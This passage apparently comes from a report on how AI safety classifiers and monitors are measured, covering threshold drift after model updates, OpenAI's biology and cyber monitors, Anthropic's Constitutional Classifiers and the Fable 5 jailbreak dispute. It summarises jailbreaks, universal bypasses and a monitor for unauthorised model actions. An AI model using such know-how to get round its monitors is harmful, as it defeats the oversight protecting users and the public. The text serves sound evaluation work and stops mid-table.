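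Shire and Kim trained each probe on prompts labelled harmful or harmless and set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the language model with an updated version and kept the probe and threshold unchanged. They counted the threshold as damaged if the false positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. The main results cover 18 tests on 16 updates of open models, including Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen.

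The threshold was damaged in 11 of the 18 tests. In the worst case, an update of Mistral 7B raised the probe's false positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. Recall also rose, from 39.6% to 79.1%, because the update raised the scores of both harmful and harmless prompts.

A later Mistral update instead cut the false positive rate by more than 90% and recall from 73.8% to 36.5%. This failure would be harder to notice because, as with Perspective's updates, a drop in flags can look like users are behaving better.

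In both cases the probe's AUC, which measures how well it ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, hardly changed. The largest change in any of the 18 tests was 0.0058. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but many harmless prompts can cross the threshold. A developer who reported only AUC before and after an update would not warn deployers of this.

The failure rate of 11 in 18 may overstate the risk for an ordinary upgrade. Eight of the 11 failures came from the first nine tests, most of which replaced a raw language model with its chat version and gave both the prompt without the usual chat formatting. Three of the other nine tests failed. Those tests mostly moved from one chat model to the next, which is closer to what a deployer would do. Shire and Kim caution that the two groups differ in several ways, so the kind of update may not explain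 the difference in failures. When they set the threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts instead of 1%, only six of the 18 tests failed.

The repair they tested needs no new labels. The deployer takes the harmless prompts it originally used to set the threshold, runs them through the updated model, and picks a new threshold that flags 1% of them. In the first nine tests, this brought the false positive rate back to between about 0.98% and 1.02%, against a target of 1%.

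Resetting the threshold did not always restore recall. After the worst Mistral update, recall at the new threshold was 35.1%, down from 39.6% before the update. On a second data set, it fell from 71.3% to 62.6%. A deployer who resets the threshold also needs labelled harmful prompts to find out what the probe now misses.

Stored prompts can also show when a reset is necessary. One check counts how many stored harmless prompts the probe now flags. In 156 tests on different layers of the updated models, this check detected 93.6% of the damaged thresholds and wrongly reported damage for 11.4% of the undamaged ones. A check based on falling AUC detected only 1.9% of the damaged thresholds.

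A separate guard model such as Llama Guard does not change when a deployer updates its chatbot, so these failure rates do not apply to it directly. Replacing the guard model creates a similar problem. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) tested six small models that decide when an assistant should offer a hint. The threshold that produced a 2% false alarm rate differed more than threefold between the models, and one model's F1 fell by 28 percentage points when it used another model's threshold.

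### When a deployer can ignore calibration

Hu's results partly support the view that calibration makes no difference to a deployer who only blocks or allows content. Temperature scaling made the probabilities much more accurate, but the models still missed the same harmful items and wrongly flagged the same harmless ones. A deployer who has measured recall and the false positive rate on its own traffic, and who keeps the same classifier and threshold, can use those two rates and ignore the ECE.

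Choosing a model by its expected calibration error (ECE) could be a mistake. Of the five general-purpose models Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE (12.7%) but missed the most harmful items (54%).

The objection doesn't hold if the deployer wants a different threshold. Without calibrated scores, the deployer cannot calculate a threshold from how much worse one kind of error is than the other, and has to test several on labelled examples. Calibration on the developer's test set is not enough if harm is much rarer in the deployer's traffic, as the Perspective scores showed.

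Review queues are another exception. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide suggests using category scores to send items to human reviewers. Whether calibration matters depends on how the deployer fills the queue. If reviewers always take the 500 items with the lowest confidence each day, only the order of the scores matters, and temperature scaling doesn't change it. If they take every item below a fixed confidence level, the scores' values determine how long the queue is.

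*UniGuard* (2026), which proposes a way to train guard models for better calibration, shows how much such a queue can grow. The researchers used development data to choose a confidence level at which the model would decide 80% of cases itself and send the rest for review. On three unfamiliar data sets, the model without calibration decided only 34% to 42% of cases. At those rates, a platform with 10,000 items a day and enough reviewers for 2,000 would have to review 5,800 to 6,600.

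Calibration also matters when a deployer combines classifiers. If a platform acts on the higher of two models' scores, the more overconfident model will decide too many cases. If the platform runs the models in sequence, the first model's confidence determines which cases reach the second. *SafeLens* (2026), a system for screening videos, uses a fast model for easy cases and passes a video to a slower one when the fast model's confidence is below 0.9. On validation data, the fast model handled 67.4% of the videos and classified 94.9% of those correctly, leaving uncorrected errors on 3.4% of all videos. If the fast model is overconfident about a new kind of video, more of its mistakes will skip the second check.

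## OpenAI and Google system cards: classifiers reported as part of a whole system

Outsiders could measure the calibration of Llama Guard and WildGuard because anyone can download those models. The classifiers that OpenAI runs around ChatGPT aren't available to download, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from OpenAI's system cards. The cards contain results for the chatbot alone, the classifiers alone and the two together, and a reader has to distinguish between these.

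### Two biology monitors in ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code. This version was the first product that OpenAI treated as having "High" biological and chemical capability, which requires extra safeguards under the company's own rules. These safeguards include two classifiers, which OpenAI calls monitors. They check users' messages, calls to outside tools and final answers across all of the product's traffic.

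The first monitor is a fast classifier that checks whether content is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model classifies the content using OpenAI's taxonomy of biological threats and determines whether the user may see it. The taxonomy separates help with weapons, high-risk "dual-use" work (such as vaccine research that could also help someone produce a pathogen) and general science.

| Monitor | What it must recognise | Recall | Precision | F1 |
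|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Biology among all conversations | 96.0% | 73.7% | 83.4% |
| Second | Weapons or high-risk dual-use content among other biology | 83.8% | 64.7% | 73.0% |

OpenAI tested the first monitor on data resembling real traffic, with synthetic labels, and chose a threshold that gave at least 95% recall. It tested the second on deliberately hard examples, including attacks that an earlier version had missed and borderline cases between high and low risk, all labelled by biology experts. The second monitor may therefore catch more than 83.8% of the dangerous content in ordinary use.

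The 96% is the share of biology content that the first monitor recognises as biology, and most of that content is presumably harmless. The system catches dangerous content only if both monitors flag it, so it would catch about 80% of that content if both recall figures held.

The card doesn't report a false positive rate for either monitor, and readers can't calculate one because it doesn't state what share of the test items were dangerous. The second monitor wrongly flagged 46% of the safe items if half the items in its test were dangerous, or 11% if a fifth were. A false alarm from the first monitor only triggers a second check, but one from the second can block a legitimate researcher. OpenAI acknowledges that it gave up some precision for recall and that the monitors will sometimes block safe uses, but a university laboratory deciding whether to adopt the product would still not know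 how often to expect this.

### What later cards added and dropped

OpenAI used the same two-stage design for GPT-5. Its *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2, describes the overall safety approach as largely unchanged. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) covers the first general-purpose model for which OpenAI extended its High capability safeguards to cybersecurity.

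The published figures for the biology monitors changed more than the design did:

| Product | Date of card | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 96.0% and 83.8%, by stage | 73.7% and 64.7%, by stage | No |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | No | No | No |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 94.8%, both stages together | No | No |

OpenAI described its biology safeguards for GPT-5.5 without reporting numbers. Expert testers could get dangerous answers out of the model itself, but the second-stage classifier identified the relevant high-priority attacks. This is reassuring about the attacks the testers found, but it doesn't give readers a miss rate for any others.

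OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) restored a recall figure and added one for cybersecurity. It also gives separate figures for users' messages and the model's answers:

| Recall of the monitoring system | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Users' messages | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Model's answers | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

The 94.8% is not evidence of improvement over the 83.8% from 2025, because OpenAI used different test data and measured both stages together.

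"Overall" presumably means that the system flagged the message, the answer or both. In biology, the system missed 12.3% of messages and 10.3% of answers. If those misses were unrelated, it would miss both in only 1.3% of cases, but it missed both in 5.2%. In cybersecurity, unrelated misses would leave 5.1% of cases undetected, but the actual figure was 19.4%, hardly better than the 20.2% for answers alone. A company that assumed the two checks fail independently would badly overestimate its protection against cyberattacks.

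The newer table omits precision, so readers can't tell how much harmless biology the system flags to reach 94.8%. OpenAI also reports that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than before. Some of that activity may be legitimate, and a lower threshold would also have raised the count. OpenAI warns that harmless users may notice the friction, and it lets them retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

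The table also gives one set of figures for all three GPT-5.6 models, although their safeguards differ. Sol and Terra have activation classifiers, a type of guardrail probe that can pause an answer for checking. Luna doesn't have them. A developer who chose Luna because it is the cheapest of the three can't tell whether the 94.8% applies to it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, describes the same two-stage monitor and activation classifiers and again reports on the stages together. It also describes a new, separate monitor that looks for unauthorised actions by the model itself. OpenAI later extended the card to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, stating that they have the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts. It had made a similar statement about its August update to GPT-5.6.

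Models with "the same safeguards" may have different error rates, because OpenAI trains and tunes activation classifiers separately for each model to account for differences in internal patterns. The classifiers in GPT-6 Sol are therefore new, though their design is old, and a recall figure from July was not measured on them. Shire and Kim's experiments showed how much the error rates of such classifiers can change when the underlying model changes.

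### Why a low rate of harmful answers does not measure the classifier

A harmful request can fail because a classifier blocks it or because the chatbot refuses. The ChatGPT agent card helps separate the two by giving results for the model without its monitors. On difficult prompts from testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, the model alone gave safe responses 87.9% of the time and unsafe ones 12.1% of the time. If the second monitor caught 83.8% of the unsafe responses, about 2% of the prompts would still get an unsafe answer. The true figure could be higher, since an attack that gets past the model may also get past the monitor.

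If OpenAI had published only the 2%, readers couldn't have distinguished its monitor from one that caught just 10% of failures, paired with a model that failed on 2.2% of prompts. The difference matters to anyone who wants to use the monitor elsewhere. With a weaker chatbot that answered half of all harmful requests, about 8% of harmful requests would still get an answer under OpenAI's monitor, compared with 45% under the other one.

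OpenAI runs its main tests of disallowed content and its standard jailbreak tests without the classifiers, to make sure that the model itself behaves well, so many of the figures in its system cards don't reflect the classifiers. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) likewise distinguishes evaluating a model's behaviour from implementing safeguards. Testing the model alone is sensible, but a reader who expects system-level results could attribute the model's good behaviour or its failures to the classifiers.

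Results for the model alone show how much the system relies on its classifiers, which can change greatly between releases. OpenAI reports that in a test of severe biological requests disguised by automated attackers, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3% and GPT-6 Astra refused 98.2%. OpenAI had designed the attacks to beat earlier models, so Sol's low score was expected and doesn't describe ordinary use. Still, Sol depended almost entirely on its outer safeguards against these attacks while Astra hardly needed them, even though both systems could have had the same low rate of harmful answers.

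A test of Astra by SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, raises the same problem. With its safeguards, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones. OpenAI's card compares this with 66.2% and 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the comparison doesn't specify whether Sol's filters were on during its test. If they were off, switching filters on could account for some of the 17-point gain in correct refusals and some of the rise in refused harmless requests, from 1% to 4.7%. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the best models on this test refuse over 90% of high-risk prompts by combining safeguards in the model with safeguards around it.

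The best way to isolate a classifier's contribution is to run the same test with and without it. OpenAI did this for one attack on GPT-5.6 Sol, using a set of cybersecurity tasks called CyberGym:

| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No attack, ordinary use of the model's abilities | 83.6% |
| Attack, with blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Attack, with the safeguards as they first stood | 10.0% |
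| Attack, after further fixes | 0% |

The attack got past the model's refusals with almost no loss of ability, and blocking then cut its success rate from 73% to 0%. This is much stronger evidence about the safeguards than a low overall rate of harmful answers would be. But it covers only one attack, and the 0% was measured after OpenAI had studied that attack and fixed the weakness. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with privileged access to the safeguards, found other attacks in every round of its own testing, often within hours. These were universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests without being redesigned for each. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expects more testing to find similar ones.

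Results from human testing can be mistaken for attack success rates. Specialist testers made 179 submissions about ChatGPT agent, and 16 of them (9%) exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. That percentage isn't an attack success rate, because the testers submitted only conversations they considered unsafe or worth reviewing, and OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts they made.

### A guardrail's share of the refusals

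In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured how many refusals came from a guard model and how many from the chatbot behind it. When the guard model blocks a request, the system returns a fixed message without passing the request to the chatbot. They counted these fixed messages, then used a language model to count the chatbot's own refusals among the remaining responses. The guard model's share is its blocks divided by all refusals.

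The main experiment used the guard model WildGuard with two open chatbots, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. For each combination of chatbot and disguise, the researchers sent 100 harmful requests. They varied only what WildGuard could read:

| What WildGuard read | Its blocks per 100 requests | Chatbot's refusals | WildGuard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All of them | 0% |
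| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request, without the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

WildGuard reads only text, so it could not detect a request in an image. This case and the second can both occur in real use. The third can't, because a real attacker would not hand over the undisguised request, but researchers can create it by accident. Zhang and colleagues found that the reference software for one defence has a single field for the prompt and can't distinguish what the attacker sent from what the benchmark recorded. Four other released testing programs had the same limitation.

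Giving WildGuard the undisguised request cut measured attack success from 25–48% to 1%. A card that reported the 1% without stating which input the classifier received would describe protection that no deployer could get.

A second experiment shows why the chatbot's own refusals matter. When 100 harmful requests were presented in images, a text-only guard model blocked none of them, but the chatbot behind it, InternVL3-8B, refused 91. A guard model that could read images blocked 99, and the system as a whole refused all 100. The two systems look similarly safe with this chatbot, but not with Pixtral-12B, which answers such requests much more readily. Attacks on Pixtral-12B succeeded 60% of the time without a guard model, 2% with the one that reads images, and 59% and 61% with two text-only ones.

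Zhang and colleagues stress that the share of refusals does not measure the share of harm prevented. A guard model that checks requests first is credited with blocking many that the chatbot would have refused anyway, so removing WildGuard would not necessarily produce 28 more harmful answers. The count is more informative for a monitor that checks finished answers, because the chatbot has already written every harmful answer that the monitor blocks.

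The paper also reports tests of three Gemini models through Google's online service, where outsiders see only the final response. An empty response may come from a filter that the tester doesn't control, and the researchers counted these as refusals. For the experiments on what a defence can read, they relied on open chatbots, which have no hidden vendor filter. The Gemini results still show how a careless test can exaggerate a defence's effect. One defence seemed to reduce attack success on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by 63 percentage points, but when it received only what the attacker had sent, the reduction was 3 points and not statistically significant.

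### Reasons for reporting on the whole system

OpenAI's emphasis on the whole system is reasonable. The monitor always runs alongside other safeguards, so its 16.2% miss rate on hard cases would overstate users' chance of getting a dangerous answer. OpenAI also expects anyone planning serious harm to need many successful requests over weeks or months, during which the company may notice and ban the account. OpenAI therefore worries less about one response that gets past one layer than about a method that works repeatedly.

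The company also trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that the layers are less likely to fail together. Only a test of the whole system can show whether this worked. The overlap between missed messages and missed answers in GPT-5.6 shows that multiplying the error rates of separate checks can be misleading.

The other reason for limited disclosure is that details could help attackers. OpenAI describes its public account of ChatGPT agent's safeguards as a summary of an internal report that contains such details. This is a strong argument for withholding the wording of policies or examples of missed attacks. It is weaker for average error rates, since OpenAI itself published precision for both monitors in July 2025 and a false positive rate on ordinary biology questions would help an attacker little.

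Information about which layer stopped a particular request is more sensitive. Zhang and colleagues cite research by Hackett and Garraghan in which outsiders infer which layer it was and use that knowledge to choose an attack. A developer could still publish how many requests each layer stopped in a large test without revealing which layer stopped any given request. Its test logs should already contain these counts.

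### Decisions that system-level figures can support

A business can reasonably use system-level figures if it gives its staff ChatGPT as OpenAI supplies it. SecureBio's test suggests that Astra might refuse 47 of every 1,000 harmless biology questions the staff ask, if their questions resemble those in the test. The business doesn't need to know whether the model or a monitor would refuse them. A regulator assessing the risk from the finished product can also use these figures, as can a buyer comparing two complete products on the same test.

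The figures apply only to the tested configuration. The UK AI Security Institute took six hours to develop an attack on GPT-5.5 that worked for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. Customers therefore can't use the earlier result to judge how well the released product resists attack.

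Special access can change a system just as much. OpenAI gives vetted security teams a less restricted setting called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI reports that, in tests that required working demonstrations of software flaws, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks under the standard settings and 92% with Daybreak Blue. An employer whose security team has this access shouldn't rely on results from the standard product.

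Developers who build on OpenAI's models also need to know what happens after a false alarm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the company's safeguards may occasionally interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. If the monitor for unauthorised actions interrupts a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but if the task is running through a developer's own application, it stops. The document doesn't give a rate for these interruptions, so a developer planning to run thousands of long tasks would have to measure it in a trial.

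## Claude Fable 5: a dispute over how well its classifiers worked

Anthropic also protects its chatbot, Claude, with classifiers that outsiders cannot download. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Anthropic's two newest models after learning that researchers had bypassed their classifiers, and Anthropic took both models offline worldwide for almost three weeks. The company maintained that the bypass had exposed no dangerous new ability. Anthropic had been publishing figures about its classifiers for over a year, but they could not settle the disagreement.

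### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic calls its design Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a list of rules about allowed and forbidden content. For example, Claude may give a recipe for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude writes many sample prompts and answers based on the rules, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on these samples. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives results for two versions of the system.

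The first version was a prototype that blocked questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. By its estimate, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying over two months, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run.

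Anthropic tested the improved version automatically on 10,000 jailbreak prompts it had generated. Without classifiers, 86% of the prompts worked on Claude, compared with 4.4% with them. In a random sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. They increased the computing required by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak came from testing the prototype, so that result and the 0.38-point rise describe different systems.

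The classifiers did less well in a public demonstration in February 2025. Over a week, 339 people got past at least one of its eight questions about chemical weapons, and together they spent about 3,700 hours on it. In the last two days, four of them got answers to all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., January 2026) described a system that needs 3.5% of the extra computing that the previous design needed. A guardrail probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a second classifier, which reads the user's message and Claude's answer together. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of queries.

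Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, from 0.38%. That baseline is doubtful because it was a 0.38-point rise in refusals, too small to distinguish from chance. Cunningham and colleagues also report that the previous design refused 0.073% of production queries, which would make the drop 32%. The 0.05% rate itself is more useful. It counts every flagged query, including any harmful ones, so the false positive rate on that traffic can hardly have been higher.

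### Synthetic attacks, hours and refusals

These figures answer different questions:

| Figure | What Anthropic counted | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4% | Successes among 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts | How well the classifiers stop attacks that the developer thought of |
| 1,736 hours, one serious weakness | Human effort against the 2026 system | Roughly how hard skilled people find it to break |
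| 0.05% | Flagged queries in a month of ordinary traffic | How often the system interrupts users |

Even two figures for attacks can be impossible to compare. In human testing of the previous design, Cunningham and colleagues counted 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, or 0.0019%. The synthetic test's figure for the same general design, 4.4%, is more than 2,000 times as high. The synthetic test measured how often individual prompts succeeded, while the human testing counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability only if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Many of the testers' queries would also have been steps in developing an attack.

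Hours are also hard to convert into a rate, because they depend on who is trying and what help they have. Participants in the public demonstration had an automatic grader that showed them whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out.

The human tests of the old and new designs used similar methods, and the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities fell from 0.019 to 0.005 per thousand queries. But the newer rate is based on only one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. Even if the attempts were independent, the 95% interval for that rate would run from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the older rate. The new design may well be stronger, but this comparison can't establish that.

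### The release of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Less than three months earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had judged a model of this class too disruptive for any existing safeguards and limited it to a handful of organisations. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went to vetted organisations that defend critical software. The public version came with new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers).

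When a classifier flagged a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user received a notice. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, this switch was automatic only in Anthropic's own apps. When developers called the model from their own software, flagged requests were blocked unless the developers had set up the switch themselves. A company that had read only about the switch could therefore have built a product that stopped working whenever a classifier wrongly flagged a request.

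Anthropic published several kinds of evidence about attacks on the cybersecurity classifiers:

| Test | What the testers attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts over some 1,000 hours; two jailbreaks for single tasks, none universal |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions, no jailbreak |
| Automated attacker | Fable 5 | 5% of short tasks completed |
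| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | No compliance with harmful single requests, even with 30 public jailbreaks |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A jailbreak for single requests within hours |

The last two results are compatible because the partner tried published attacks, while the institute developed a new one. After about two more days, the institute could sometimes get the model to complete several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably the whole task. A developer who published only the partner's result could truthfully report a 0% attack success rate for safeguards that experts had broken in an afternoon.

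In its announcement, Anthropic summarised the bounty as over 1,000 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak. It disclosed only in the system card that nearly all of this effort went into attacking a different model, Opus 4.8. It also acknowledged there that the probe on Opus 4.8 was not identical to the one on Fable 5, and that participants could not automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block.

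The card also includes something close to a recall figure. In a test of the model's ability to exploit software flaws, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, though nobody was trying to evade them. But the flags came after an average of 27 turns, and a security team would want to know how much of the work the model had completed by then.

### Why the share of diverted sessions is not a false positive rate

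Anthropic warned in the announcement that the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests, and gave one number for the inconvenience: they triggered, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. This is a flag rate. It combines correct flags with false alarms and reveals nothing about missed harm. Suppose Fable 5 handled 10,000 sessions and diverted 400 of them, or 4%. All three of these invented situations fit:

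| Situation | Harmful sessions | Harmful sessions diverted | Harmless sessions diverted | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 380 | 100% | 3.8% |
| B | 20 | 5 | 395 | 25% | 4.0% |
| C | 300 | 300 | 100 | 100% | 1.0% |

If harmful sessions are rare, the figure means that the classifiers can't have diverted much more than 5% of harmless sessions overall, but the rate for a particular group of users could be much higher. If 500 of the 10,000 sessions were harmless conversations about biology, and 375 of those were among the 400 diversions, the classifiers would divert a biology teacher from Fable 5 in three sessions out of four.

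The rate also depends on whether it counts sessions or requests. If each session has 20 requests, and each request has an independent 0.25% chance of triggering a classifier, then about 4.9% of sessions will include at least one diversion. Comparing "5% of sessions" with the 0.05% of queries from January would suggest that Fable 5's classifiers flagged 100 times as much, when on these assumptions they flagged five times as much.

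The system card contains figures that look more like a false positive rate. Anthropic reports that in a general test across 16 areas of its usage policy, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests without a system prompt and 0.49% on the company's website. The switch to Opus 4.8 was active during the test, so a diverted request that Opus answered presumably counted as a success. Neither this test nor the card's cybersecurity chapter gives a false positive rate for the new cybersecurity or biology classifiers.

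### Reports of false alarms

Complaints started almost immediately. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* gave "What is protein?" as an example of a question that triggered the filters. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On the programming benchmark ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. A software company that had relied on the 5% figure to predict how often its programmers would get the stronger model could have been badly wrong. Fortune (2026) quoted a more favourable early user, Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School, who found that Fable 5 outperformed nearly every other public model he had used "by a considerable margin".

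The best available question-level measurement of false alarms comes from a small, undated test on the website seconds0, whose author gives no other name. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* gave Fable 5 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic exam, 15 from each of eight subjects. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Questions blocked by Fable 5's classifiers |
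|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

The headline rate of 36% depends on the choice of subjects. Half the questions were about life sciences or chemistry, and the classifiers blocked 72% of those and none of the others. If only a tenth of the questions had come from these subjects, the overall rate would have been about 7%. The rates for individual subjects are also imprecise, because each subject had only fifteen questions. Even for high-school biology, where the classifiers blocked all fifteen, the 95% interval for the block rate runs from about 80% to 100%.

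Whether these blocks were errors depends on the standard used. Anthropic had announced that most biology and chemistry requests would go to Opus 4.8 for the time being. Under that policy, the classifier correctly blocked a question about natural selection in giraffes, and its errors were the four virology questions it let through. To a student, blocking the giraffe question was obviously a false alarm. A published false positive rate is therefore ambiguous unless the developer states whether "harmless" means harmless in fact or allowed by the current policy.

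A different safeguard, meant to prevent Fable 5 from helping competitors develop advanced AI, at first gave users worse answers without telling them. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* criticised this secrecy and then welcomed Anthropic's quick reversal, though it considered the damage to trust only partly repaired. By 11 June, requests flagged by this safeguard were also going to Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. A silent safeguard also prevents outsiders from measuring false alarms, because they can't tell when it has intervened.

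### The disputed jailbreak and the withdrawal

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026), a summary on a security news site, names the Commerce Department as the enforcing agency. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order required the company to keep foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the models. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

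The order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, argued that the model's restriction on creating cyberattacks had failed within days. Anthropic disputed the importance of the bypass but did not deny that it had happened. It found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration code. Anthropic concluded from this that the technique had given access only to routine defensive work.

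Schneier is right that people could get past the restriction, but doing so may still have given attackers nothing new, as Anthropic argues. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is relevant evidence for this, although the company ran the comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the result. Its description of the work as purely defensive is harder to accept, because after the models returned, Anthropic listed writing exploits as a high-risk activity that the classifiers are meant to block. The demonstration may have been harmless because other models could write it too, but it was not routine by Anthropic's own categories.

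### The return and the 99% figure

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an additional classifier. Anthropic reports that this classifier blocks the technique Amazon described in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

The 99% figure is recall on one known attack, measured after Anthropic had trained a classifier to stop it, so it can't be used to predict whether other attacks would succeed. Anthropic doesn't state how many attempts it tested or how much they varied. It does explain that in the few cases the classifier misses, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

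The announcement gives no figure for the increase in false alarms. Customers deciding whether to go back to Fable 5 for programming therefore had a figure for the new classifier's benefit but only a warning about false alarms. One indication of their extent comes from the personal blog Rentier Digital, which reports that the benchmark project BridgeMind repeated its tests the day after Fable 5 returned, and 9 of 12 debugging tasks went to Opus 4.8. BridgeMind scored each of those as zero, which accounts for most of the fall in Fable 5's debugging score from 86.2 to 25.9. With only 12 tasks, the estimate is rough, but even the lower end of the 95% interval for the share diverted (about 47% to 91%) is far above 5%.

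Anthropic also cites the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change and, in Anthropic's words, agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". Without the number of attempts, the tasks or the success rate, readers can't compare this judgment with the UK institute's findings.

### The safety margin

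Anthropic said the false alarms were partly deliberate. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and calls these requests the safety margin. It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release.

A wider margin means a lower score threshold for blocking requests. Suppose clearly dangerous requests usually score around 0.9, and an attacker can disguise one so that it scores 0.6. A threshold of 0.7 would let the disguised request through, while a threshold of 0.4 would block it. The lower threshold would also block every harmless request that scores between 0.4 and 0.7.

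The margin also affects what counts as a successful jailbreak. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds. Minor jailbreaks get an answer to a request inside the margin, narrow harmful ones unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Anthropic considered the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June to be minor. If a developer widened the margin to block more harmless requests, an attack success rate that counted all three kinds together would rise, even if no more dangerous requests got through.

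Outsiders can apply this distinction only if they know where the margin lies. Anthropic published a guide to this after the models returned, dividing cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better verify users |
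| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find, scanning public systems | Allow many, but block "a large fraction" |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, analysing logs | Allow; any block is a false alarm |

The false positive rate depends heavily on whether requests in the third row count as harmless. Suppose the classifiers block 150 of 300 low-risk dual-use requests and 35 of 700 benign ones. The false positive rate is 5% if only benign requests count as harmless and 18.5% if both kinds do. The guide gives neither rate, and "a large fraction" could mean a fifth or four-fifths. A company whose staff scan their own networks for known flaws needs the figure for the third row.

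A wide margin is still a reasonable choice for a new model with dangerous abilities. Anthropic argues that the alternative was to delay the model for everyone, including the many users who never ask about security or biology. That argument supports accepting false alarms, but not failing to measure them.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic attributed part of the crisis to the lack of an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. In early July it published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The five levels are CJS-0 (no severity), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the last.

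The level comes from four measures:

| Measure | What it assesses | What gives a high score |
|---|---|---|
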